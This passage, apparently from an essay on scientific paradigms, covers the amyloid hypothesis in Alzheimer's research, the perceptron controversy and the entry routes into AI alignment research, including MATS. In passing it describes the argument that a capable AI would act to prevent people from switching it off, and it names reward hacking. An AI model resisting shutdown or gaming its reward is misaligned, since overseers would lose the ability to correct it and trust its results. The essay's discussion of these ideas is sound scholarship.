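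A subfield whose social index was one standard deviation below average had 74 per cent higher odds of collapse than one whose index was one standard deviation above (95 per cent range 44 to 111 per cent). The model allows for the subfield's age, size, growth and citations. The scientific index had a smaller effect, about 50 per cent by the printed coefficient. Collapse is rare, so 74 per cent higher odds means a rise from roughly 2.6 to 4.5 collapses per thousand subfields a year.

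Kang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Piero Anversa's work on regenerating heart muscle from stem cells. His group's papers quickly gathered many citations, mostly from researchers close to the group, while he sat on journal boards and grant panels and reviewed hundreds of papers for one leading journal. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and journals retracted more than 30 papers amid claims of fabricated data. An early paper on cancer immunotherapy, by contrast, gained citations slowly but from a much wider range of researchers, and the work led to a Nobel Prize in 2018.

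Most collapses involve no misconduct, and a collapse in citations does not necessarily mean that the work was wrong. If a small group supplies most of a subfield's citations, the total will fall sharply when the group changes topic, whether it has solved the problem or given up. Kang and colleagues accept that close-knit groups may be needed to start risky projects.

The model includes the deaths of star scientists only as a control. Subfields that lost a star had about 13 per cent lower odds of collapse than matched subfields whose stars survived (coefficient −0.138). The range runs from 26 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher, so the deaths may have made no difference, and there is no sign that they made collapse more likely. Subfields where the star had written a larger share of the papers were more likely to collapse, but this is only a correlation.

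Funding left the collapsed subfields more slowly than readers did. In more than 80 per cent of them, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six grants by 2019. Researchers who had entered a subfield just before its collapse published less over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. A closed circle can therefore attract newcomers and funding for some time, but in these subfields it eventually lost readers' attention.

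### Papers that people cite because they are useful

Sometimes a paper remains the most cited in its field because its method works. Chu and Evans note that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. That paper, which Marion Bradford published in 1976, describes a quick way to measure the protein in a sample. Biologists cite it when they use the method, and its high citation count does not stop anyone from proposing a new theory.

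A short list of shared papers can also help a field advance. Two laboratories that measure protein the same way can compare their results, and a student who has read the same twenty papers as everyone else can follow a talk on an unfamiliar problem.

Scientists stop citing some ideas because everyone accepts them. Physicists who use the second law of thermodynamics don't usually cite Clausius, so citation counts can miss the most firmly established ideas in a subject as well as its neglected ones.

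Someone has to read the papers to tell a useful canon from an unfounded one. Greenberg searched 766 papers to examine one claim, which he chose because it mattered to patients. Repeating this for randomly chosen claims, including some that later experiments confirmed, would show how often authors leave out contrary evidence and whether they do so less when the claim is true.

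## Amyloid in Alzheimer's research and neural networks in AI as two test cases

β amyloid, the protein in the muscle claim that Greenberg traced, has also dominated research on Alzheimer's disease for more than thirty years. Some researchers blame a small circle of influential colleagues for that. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, have the opposite history. Most AI researchers gave them up around 1970, and decades later the approach came back and took over the field. Both disputes have run long enough to show who held the posts and the money, what evidence could settle the question, and what loosened the dominant approach's hold.

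### Why researchers settled on amyloid

In 1906 the German doctor Alois Alzheimer found sticky plaques between the brain cells of a woman who had died with dementia, and tangled filaments inside the cells. In 1984 scientists worked out the sequence of the protein fragment in the plaques, β amyloid, which cells cut from a longer protein called APP. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, holds that a build-up of this fragment starts the disease. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* describes the hypothesis as a chain in which the build-up alters a second protein, tau, which forms the tangles, and also causes inflammation and damages the connections between neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should slow or prevent dementia.

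The best evidence came from genetics. Mutations in three genes, APP, PS1 and PS2, raise amyloid levels, and people who carry them develop Alzheimer's before 65. But early-onset Alzheimer's makes up only about 5 per cent of cases, and there were signs that the common form might differ. In 1991 a pathologist found plaques in old people who had died without dementia. The amount of plaque in the brain regions that form memories also correlates poorly with a patient's impairment. Removing amyloid partly restored the memory that mice engineered to carry a human amyloid mutation had lost, but for many years it did not restore memory in any patient.

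The step from the rare form to the common one had institutional backing. APM Reports (2019) traces it to the 1970s, when a handful of neurologists and leaders at the new National Institute on Aging argued that mental decline in old age was the same disease as the rare one seen in middle age. They told Congress that enough money would soon bring a cure. Merging the two diseases turned a small field into a large one, and genetic findings from a few families now seemed to apply to millions of people. Zaven Khachaturian, who once directed the institute's Alzheimer's research and helped build the field by overseeing its early funding, told Beckstrom (2019), in *Alzheimer's research*, that amyloid had gradually become "an infallible belief system".

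### The complaints, and the replies

In June 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley published an investigation in STAT, a health news site, based on more than two dozen interviews with scientists who worked outside the amyloid hypothesis. They said the hypothesis's supporters had influenced which papers top journals accepted, who won grants and tenure, and who spoke at conferences. Rachael Neve, who had co-led the discovery of an amyloid-related gene in 1987, wanted to study how neurons die. She said her NIH programme officer told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her grants. She left the field a decade later.

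Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients in 1991. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected the paper. In 2004 she applied unsuccessfully for a fellowship meant for research that challenges orthodoxy. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but two dismissed the idea, one of them as "a fringe topic". In 2010 another reviewer objected that few of her papers had appeared in leading journals, so the earlier rejections counted against her.

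A process like this can exclude unorthodox ideas even if most reviewers are fair. Suppose that one reviewer in five is hostile to such ideas, and that one hostile review out of four is enough to reject an application. The chance that none of the four reviewers is hostile is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so 59 per cent of unorthodox proposals are rejected. If only one reviewer in twenty is hostile to an orthodox proposal, the chance of rejection for this reason is about 19 per cent.

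Begley also found researchers who avoided ideas that were unlikely to be funded. A postdoctoral researcher at Mount Sinai in New York moved to a safer subject after his supervisor's grant applications on the survival of neurons scored too low for the panel to discuss. Private funding was also hard to get, because drug companies and investors took advice from the same leading academics. Raymond Tesi, who wanted to develop a drug against inflammation in the brain, said he could barely get a meeting without an amyloid project. Tesi, who had a rival drug to promote, estimated that 90 per cent of spending on Alzheimer's research and drug development in 2015 assumed that amyloid was the target.

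Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, a leading amyloid researcher, told Begley that reviewers had a duty to choose the most promising studies and had done so. He denied that more openness would have brought progress sooner. He and other supporters blamed the NIH's Alzheimer's budget, which was $425 million in 2012 and $2.4 billion in 2019. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, another prominent supporter, also blamed the budget and denied that anyone had deliberately tried to block rivals, but he conceded, against his own interest, that broader research would have left the field "more advanced now".

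The testimony is consistent and includes particular decisions, so it is hard to dismiss. But it comes from people who lost out in a system that rejects most applications of every kind, and Begley chose interviewees from outside the dominant view. A fair test would compare the success rates of amyloid and non-amyloid applications of similar quality, much as Li did to measure bias on NIH panels. The small budget that defenders cite only partly answers the complaint, because panels that had to choose could still have chosen a wider range of ideas.

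### How much rested on the 2006 paper

Another accusation is that the hypothesis depended on fraud. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had isolated a cluster of amyloid molecules, called Aβ*56, from the brains of mice with memory loss. When they injected it into healthy young rats, the rats' memory got worse. Piller recalls in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an extract from his book *Doctored*, that a whistleblower with a background in dementia research contacted him in December 2021. Piller's report in *Science* the following July described signs that someone had altered images in the 2006 paper, which by then had more than 2,000 citations. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024.

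Very little of the amyloid hypothesis rested on this paper. The genetic discoveries came more than ten years earlier, and companies had been testing an amyloid vaccine in patients by 2001. None of the approved drugs targets Aβ*56. Lecanemab grew out of research on a mutation, found in a Swedish family, that produces a different kind of amyloid cluster. The paper encouraged work that treated small soluble clusters as the harmful form of amyloid, and some laboratories probably wasted years on it. But other groups had found evidence about other clusters, and Selkoe, who favoured the idea that soluble clusters were the harmful form, had reported that he could not find Aβ*56 in human tissue.

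The extract's heading, that misconduct stalled a cure, is therefore an overstatement. The paper is better evidence of a problem with citation, because researchers kept citing it in support of a popular idea after a leading supporter of that idea had failed to find the substance it described.

### What the drug trials found

Between 2002 and 2012, 99.6 per cent of the Alzheimer's drugs in development failed, according to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could explain each failed amyloid drug without giving up the hypothesis. The drug might have removed too little amyloid, removed the wrong form, or been given after the damage was done. Some of these explanations were reasonable, and the last may be right. But each new trial took years and hundreds of patients, so the field had low power in Akerlof and Michaillat's sense, and its results did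 little to show who was backing the right idea.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped its trials of the antibody aducanumab because an early analysis predicted they would fail. It then reversed its view of the data, and in 2021 the FDA approved the drug against the advice of most of its outside experts. *Targeting Amyloid-β Proteins as Potential Alzheimer’s Disease Therapeutics* lists aducanumab as discontinued in 2024.

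Two later antibodies gave clearer results. In 2023, van Dyck and colleagues published the main trial of lecanemab in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Sims and colleagues published the main trial of donanemab in *JAMA*. Doctors in both trials rated patients' memory and daily functioning on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
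| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

Patients on placebo in the lecanemab trial worsened by about 0.09 points a month, so a difference of 0.45 points after a year and a half amounts to a delay of about five months. The same calculation for donanemab also gives about five months. The donanemab trial's main measure was a different scale that combines thinking and daily tasks. On that scale, the drug slowed decline by 22 per cent among all participants and 35 per cent among those with less tau in the brain. Sims and colleagues attributed three deaths to the treatment.

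Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a benefit of this size. A common estimate of the smallest noticeable change is about one point for people with mild impairment. Supporters reply that this threshold applies to change in one person, not to the difference between two group averages, and that the difference might widen with time. Some patients may also have guessed from swelling or infusion reactions that they were receiving the drug, which could have influenced the ratings.

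These results give both sides some support, though neither had predicted them exactly. Amyloid seems to contribute to the disease, since antibodies that remove it slow the decline, and the critics who told Begley and Beckstrom in 2019 that the whole idea had failed were premature. But donanemab reduced plaque in most participants to the level found in people without the disease, and they still declined about 70 per cent as fast as those on placebo. By the time symptoms appear, something other than plaque causes most of the damage.

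### Alzheimer's research in 2025 and 2026

Trials have spread to other targets, but slowly. *The Evolution of Randomized Clinical Trial Designs to Assess Therapeutics* classified 203 Alzheimer's trials by what their drugs targeted. Drugs aimed at amyloid made up 60 of the 167 trials from 2007 to 2024 (35.9 per cent). Their share was 8 of 41 (19.5 per cent) between 2019 and 2021, against 41 per cent in the other years from 2007 to 2024. With so few trials, the true drop could be much smaller. Drugs aimed at tau made up 4 of the 36 trials from 2022 to 2024.

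At the start of 2025, companies and universities were running 182 trials of 138 drugs, according to *Rethinking Alzheimer's Disease Therapy*. *The Clinical Trials Landscape for Alzheimer's Disease* covered a wider set of 362 drugs and found that amyloid was still the most common target, while tau, gene and cell therapies were becoming more common.

Funding is harder to divide by target. The 2022 *Science* investigation reported that the NIH spent about 1.6 billion dollars that year on projects mentioning amyloid, roughly half its Alzheimer's spending. A project on inflammation may mention amyloid only in passing, or because its author was following the sort of advice Neve received, so half is probably an upper limit on the share that went to testing the hypothesis. That is well below the 90 per cent Tesi estimated for 2015, although his figure also covered industry and foundations.

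Speakers at the *Alzheimer's Research UK Research Conference 2026* treated the amyloid drugs as a milestone but expected to need other targets and combinations of drugs. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's* (2022) had already described many scientists turning to faults inside brain cells. However, *Beyond the streetlight* (Cary, Wiley and colleagues, February 2026) pointed out that trials still concentrate on well-studied biology. It found little overlap between those trials' targets and the ones that large genetic and molecular datasets link to a high risk of the disease.

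Rival ideas have so far not done better once they reached patients, which suggests that gatekeepers are not the main reason for the lack of a treatment. Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that antibodies against tau began to fail in 2019, and that three of the failed antibodies bound to the same end of the protein. An antiviral trial that began at Columbia University in 2017 tested the idea for which Itzhaki had sought support, and in 2025 its researchers reported that the drug had not helped. Guth (2026), in an opinion piece on 567 trials, finds uniformly negative results for amyloid, tau, inflammation, metabolism and synapses. He blames the way researchers define the disease, when they treat it and how they measure success.

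The rival approaches had less time and money for development. A drug based on thirty years of basic research has a better chance of working than one based on five, and a single negative trial in people who are already ill does not rule out prevention. Amyloid researchers long made the same argument about their own failures. Even so, the record weakens the claim that there was a cure to be found outside the amyloid field. It is still unknown whether a broader field would have found more by now.

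Amyloid's dominance weakened without the death of any eminent scientist. Selkoe, Aisen and Hardy were all still working when the range of trials widened. Repeated failures led companies to try other approaches, and a budget more than five times as large let panels fund competing ideas without taking money from amyloid research.

### What the perceptron could not do

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the best-known early neural network in the late 1950s. His perceptron learned to sort patterns from examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After an error, it adjusts the weights. Researchers in the rival approach, symbolic AI, wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules.

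In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proved that such a device cannot learn some simple tasks. One is "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With inputs of 0 or 1, weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the perceptron would need

0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

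The first condition makes the output no when both inputs are off, the next two make it yes when only one is on, and the last makes it no when both are on. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer removes the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another whether both are, and a third can answer yes when only the first fires. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the units in the middle, because an error at the output did not show which of them had caused it. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only one layer. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron to several layers would be sterile, though they allowed that someone might find a powerful theorem that showed otherwise.

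### How neural networks came to look refuted

Historians of AI often credit the book with ending neural network research. Olazaran (1991) interviewed the people involved for a doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, and found that most of the retreat came before the book was published. Of the three leading groups, the one at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for the work in 1966 and moved into robotics within symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow's group had turned to applying its learning rule to antennas and telephone systems. Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, including one called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak.

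Rosenblatt had depended on the Office of Naval Research, whose grants were then about $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which supported symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt's involvement in the peace movement had ruled out a security clearance, and from the mid-1960s the Pentagon increasingly wanted research with a military use.

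Minsky and Papert hoped to influence funding, and later wrote that they were motivated partly by the money and energy going into misleading attempts to apply neural networks. In 1988 Papert told The Scientist (*Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*) that they had intended only to clarify what neural networks could do. Papert (1988) also complained that the standard history cast him in a fairy tale. Minsky was blunter in 1981, before the revival, saying that the book had stopped work on perceptrons. He thought they had spent a year too long on it and solved the easy problems, which left nothing for beginners. The book thus deterred newcomers without anyone keeping them out, because a student looking for a manageable thesis would have found more in symbolic AI.

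Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that no enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine a typical perceptron, and that the abilities of larger ones were "still mostly unexplored". Block was right, but few people paid attention. Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. The approach lost its best-known advocate, as the steady-state theory did when Hoyle and Burbidge died, but Rosenblatt had already lost most of his funding and allies.

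Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the belief that Minsky and Papert had refuted neural networks to symbolic AI's rise as an institution. Its laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had the best computers and the ARPA contracts, and they trained the next generation of researchers. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the absence of competing theories as evidence for their own, though their allies had helped to bring that absence about.

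Olazaran's method partly guarantees this conclusion. He follows sociologists who hold that the better argument cannot explain who wins a scientific controversy, because scientists settle which argument counts as better through the controversy itself. A study that starts from this rule could never find that a field dropped an idea for good reasons. But his own interviews suggest that some reasons were good. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

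Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory after Minsky, made a stronger version of the point in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. He said there were no impressive results "until computers grew up". A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues similarly that early neural hardware would have needed more silicon than anyone could afford. Winston had an interest in blaming the hardware, but the scale of later systems supports his claim. Rosenblatt's first large perceptron, the Mark 1, took its input from 400 photocells. The network that won over image researchers in 2012 took in about 150,000 numbers per image and had 60 million adjustable weights.

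Doubt about multilayer networks was therefore reasonable in 1969, and so was refusing to fund a giant perceptron. But the field treated the question as closed, and hardly any grants were available for work on training several layers, though modest ones would have cost little.

### Who stayed and who came back

By the early 1970s, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. One was Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and later recalled Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his results.

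Interest revived in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method that others had found before them. It replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the network's total error E. Working backwards from the output, the method calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, then changes each weight w by

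Δw = −η × ∂E/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This assigned blame to the units in the middle, which nobody had known how to do in 1969, and networks could now learn "exclusive or".

Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, surveyed 720 neural network researchers in 1990 and asked when and why they had entered the field. They classed the earliest quarter as pioneers. Nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers had entered the field as students, compared with about 40 per cent of later entrants. Among later entrants at universities, the share was 54 per cent.

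The survey may exaggerate how far the young took up what their elders had rejected, and with it the support for Planck, because it reached only people who were still publishing in 1988 and 1989. Rappa and Debackere point out that older pioneers were more likely to have retired. Suppose 50 students and 50 established scientists entered early, and 40 of the students and 18 of the established scientists were still active at the time of the survey. Students would then make up 69 per cent of the pioneers surveyed, although the two groups had entered in equal numbers.

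Student pioneers also gave similar reasons for entering to those of established pioneers. Both groups cared more about the intellectual appeal of the subject than later entrants did, and less about funding or the opinions of leading researchers. They planned to stay for more than ten years, while later entrants planned to stay for two to five. It is unclear whether the pioneers' temperament kept them in the field or whether people without it had already left.

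Many later entrants were established scientists. Those in universities who entered after their degrees did so at an average age of 37. Olazaran cites another result by Rappa and Debackere, that 34 per cent of the field's researchers came from electrical engineering, 19 per cent from physical science and 18 per cent from computer science. Many newcomers were therefore outsiders, as in the biomedical subfields that had lost a star scientist, but the leading opponents of neural networks were still alive.

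Some of those opponents did not change their minds. In 1988 Minsky and Papert reissued their book and denied that there had been a revolution, arguing that the field's basic concepts had hardly changed. Tomaso Poggio of MIT thought there was a good possibility that neural networks would "go the way of perceptrons". But DARPA approved 33 million dollars for neural networks over 28 months, after acknowledging in its own study that it had largely abandoned the field in favour of symbolic AI. This was about 14 million a year, compared with roughly 50 million a year for AI over the previous decade. One aim of the programme was to compare neural networks with conventional methods on the same problems, such as speech recognition.

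Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, largely because of their promise. It fell again in the 1990s, when other learning methods that were easier to analyse and train matched them on many tasks. By the early 2000s Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among a small group still committed to training networks with many layers.

### The 2012 image competition

The second return of neural networks began with a competition whose organisers had no stake in them. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 they ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each team trained its program on more than a million pictures from 1,000 categories. The program then labelled new pictures whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. It could make five guesses for each picture and scored an error if all five were wrong.

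The best program in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep neural network that had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The second-best team used hand-designed features and had 26.2 per cent. The neural network made about two-fifths fewer errors than the old approach, which had stopped improving. The vast majority of entries the next year used deep neural networks.

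Rivals could not plausibly dispute the score, because everybody had faced the same pictures and nobody could have tuned a program to the hidden answers. They questioned how far the result applied. At the competition's workshop, researchers argued over whether success at naming the main object in a picture would carry over to locating several objects in a cluttered scene, which the field measured with a separate, established test. Ross Girshick, Jitendra Malik and two colleagues at Berkeley tried neural networks on that test and improved on the best previous result by more than 30 per cent. Malik was a senior figure in computer vision who had made his name with other methods.

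One year is too short for one generation to replace another, so most of this change must have come from researchers changing their minds. This fits Morgan and colleagues' finding that university departments took up deep learning without waiting for new hires. The change happened while Minsky and Papert were still alive (both died in 2016), and it did not require them to concede. The people whose agreement mattered in 2012 were vision researchers, whose careers depended on doing well in the same competitions.

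### What the comparison can bear

The two dominant approaches had similar advantages. Their supporters advised the main funders and trained the students, and in both fields people left for other subjects after watching colleagues fail to get money. But persuasion worked faster in AI, where the evidence was clearer and easier to get. A vision researcher could find out in a week whether a new method beat the old one, at little cost and without anyone's permission. An Alzheimer's researcher needed a company, hundreds of patients and several years, and then had to interpret a half-point difference on an 18-point scale.

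Neural networks needed more than cheap tests to make a comeback. Somebody also had to keep improving them through years of mediocre results before 2012. Hinton's group did this with modest support, including from a Canadian research programme that began in 2004. Stubborn scientists play the same role in Zollman's model. Hinton, who was 64 when the network won in 2012, had preserved the unfashionable idea, and two students helped him make it work.

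Neither case can show how often fields get stuck, because people picked both in hindsight. They tell the story of neural networks because the rejected approach won, and they began to investigate the amyloid field when its drugs failed. Analogue computers lost their market to digital ones in about 1965, as the perceptron groups were breaking up, and never regained it, but nobody cites them as victims of gatekeeping.

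In the 1960s Rosenblatt also tested whether injecting rats with brain extract from trained rats would transfer what the trained rats had learned. Most scientists dismissed the idea, and later work did not support it. Rosenblatt was right about perceptrons, but he backed this other unpopular idea with much the same confidence, and a funder in 1968 had no sure way to tell which deserved the money.

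The amyloid hypothesis is also still being tested. Trials of lecanemab and donanemab in people who have amyloid in the brain but no symptoms should finish in 2027. If the drugs prevent dementia, the hypothesis will have been largely right, but Itzhaki's and Neve's complaints about how panels treated their work will be just as serious. Failure would not prove that the panels were biased, since fair-minded reviewers could have backed the hypothesis on the genetic evidence they had.

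## How early alignment agendas and leading figures influence newcomers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The field is much younger than research on Alzheimer's disease or neural networks, and most of its founders are still alive. Researchers therefore cannot measure the founders' influence as Azoulay and colleagues did in the life sciences, by comparing subfields before and after a leading scientist's death. They can still study how newcomers enter the field, who teaches and pays them, and who chooses their first project.

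### Three early agendas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He argued that a highly capable AI system would pursue whatever goal it ended up with, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off. Many of today's most prominent AI safety researchers say his writings helped them decide to join the field, according to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

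No such system existed, so MIRI studied idealised ones. One was AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent that considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. A program of l bits gets a weight of 2^(−l), so a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Its equations also place the agent outside the world it reasons about, whereas a real machine is part of the world and people can alter it. MIRI's theorists worked on gaps like this one, in an agenda known as agent foundations.

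Paul Christiano worked with systems that people could already train. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that learns what people want from their choices between two examples of a system's behaviour. A model gives each example a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If behaviour A scores one point more than behaviour B, people are expected to choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Researchers adjust the scores until they fit the recorded choices, then train the system to behave in ways that score highly. Companies later used the method to train chatbots. The method breaks down when people cannot judge the behaviour in front of them, and much of Christiano's later work was about how weaker judges could supervise stronger systems. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

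Chris Olah's agenda, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of what happens inside a trained network. He and his colleagues identified what individual parts of a network detect and how the connections combine simple detectors, such as those for curves, into more complicated ones. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Christiano and Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four others. The paper set out five problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, including reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way nobody wanted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper with turning the philosophical worries of Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, into a technical agenda.

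### Ngo's four waves

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the field's members into four waves in an online discussion in late 2025. The founders, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, established the early institutions and ideas before about 2015. An "old guard", including Christiano and Olah, joined or supported them in the same years. "Safety scalers", among whom Ngo counts himself, arrived between about 2015 and 2020, when the field was becoming more professional. He classed everyone who came later as a newcomer. Ngo warned that he had based the list on gossip and intuition.

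He then asked why nobody had created a new paradigm of AI safety in the past decade. To a surprising extent, the people he found most insightful had been there from the beginning. Perhaps the early days of blogging gave the founders a chance to develop that nobody has now. Perhaps effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, changed who entered the field when it took up the cause. Or perhaps the founders of any paradigm seem brilliant to those inside it because they know their own framework better than anyone else, until its problems pile up and somebody replaces it. This last explanation is close to Kuhn's account, and it would not require the founders to hold anyone back.

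One reply suggested that the field filters out or drowns out original thinkers, or that money and social pressure push them towards accepted views. Ngo thought that Christiano, Olah and a few others had created half a paradigm, "ML safety", which had won over effective altruists but had not yet produced results impressive enough for it to take over completely. Wei Dai, a cryptographer on Ngo's list of founders, doubted the premise. Many people would say that the existing paradigms are good enough, or that the problem is just too hard.

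Dai and Ngo also disagreed about who starts fields. Ngo thought it was usually young people and outsiders, because older people have more to lose. Dai listed fields founded by established researchers, including cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation. His examples are less clear than he suggested, since Alan Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his founding paper on computation, and Ralph Merkle was a student when he helped to invent public-key cryptography. But Ngo's reason is also doubtful. Messeri found that senior geologists were the first to adopt the idea that continents move, when doing so was still risky, because they could better withstand the risk.

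### Training programmes and their mentors

The best-documented way into the field is MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pays people to spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project under a mentor, mostly in Berkeley. Its *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, *Summer 2025* lists 98 and 57, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 and 100. Over those four years, the number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to about one.

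Filan and Kidd (2025), in *MATS mentor selection*, describe a "chain of trust" in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose scholars and scholars often choose projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and requested 223 scholars in total, while MATS expected to take 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They worked at safety non-profits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations.

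A preference shared by the 12 advisers could pass down this chain to every scholar. MATS accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also chose some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset the advisers' possible biases. It originally kept the advisers' names secret so that they would rate applicants honestly. A commenter objected that outsiders could not check the chain from aggregate figures, and MATS later named some of the advisers.

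At this stage, the advisers accepted relatively few researchers working on interpretability, the most popular agenda, and relatively many working on evaluating AI systems or keeping them under control. The organisers had already said in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that they wanted to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The people in charge were therefore working against Olah's agenda, so its popularity must have come largely from the researchers who wanted to pursue it.

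Descendants of all three early agendas appear in the MATS summer 2026 programme, where fellows join "streams" that each follow a mentor's agenda. ARC had its own stream, and another covered agent foundations. Neel Nanda, who worked with Olah at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS scholars. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives a total of 446 fellows over four years, so roughly one in seven worked with him. Besides looking inside networks, Nanda now also encourages his scholars to use simpler methods, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

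Fellows' freedom to choose a project varies. A cybersecurity stream assigns the project and lets the fellow decide only the tactics, while one biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything in the area. In the "Anthropic Stream" described on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, company researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose among them or pitch their own. The researcher who pitched a project normally becomes its main mentor and makes the key decisions. According to the page, people from this stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

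Many newcomers first meet the field through an introductory course. Richard Ngo wrote the reading list for one of the most widely used, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and others have since revised it. A reading list can narrow a field without excluding anyone, because beginners tend to assume the problems on it are the main ones.

### Whom the mentors pick

An unsigned set of analyses from May 2026, apparently written for MATS's own use, shows what helped applicants when some 2,200 people applied for about 120 summer places. One question asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a reference ordering. The table, from MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, divides the applicants into fifths by score.

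| Applicants by score | Average score | Shortlisted by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants who agreed most with the reference ordering were four times as likely to make a shortlist as those who agreed least. This looks like homophily, but applicants who have studied the field will know the usual ordering and may also be better prepared for the work. The analysis recommends keeping the question as a quick screen, although the score is a weak guide to individual cases. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant outscores another randomly chosen applicant about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Two people who rank the risks identically may also support rival agendas.

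Connections helped as well. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams shortlisted 19.6 per cent of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2 per cent of the rest. The rest include 412 people with no reference on file, many of whom had left the process early. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9 per cent, so applicants with such a referee were still about twice as likely to be shortlisted.

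MATS (2026), the overview of all the analyses, found that having a safety referee was only modestly associated with mentors' later ratings of fellows in earlier cohorts, and that other information in the application mostly accounted for the link. Applications as a whole explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings are an imperfect measure of research ability because mentors had usually helped choose the fellows they rated.

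### Forums, funders and employers

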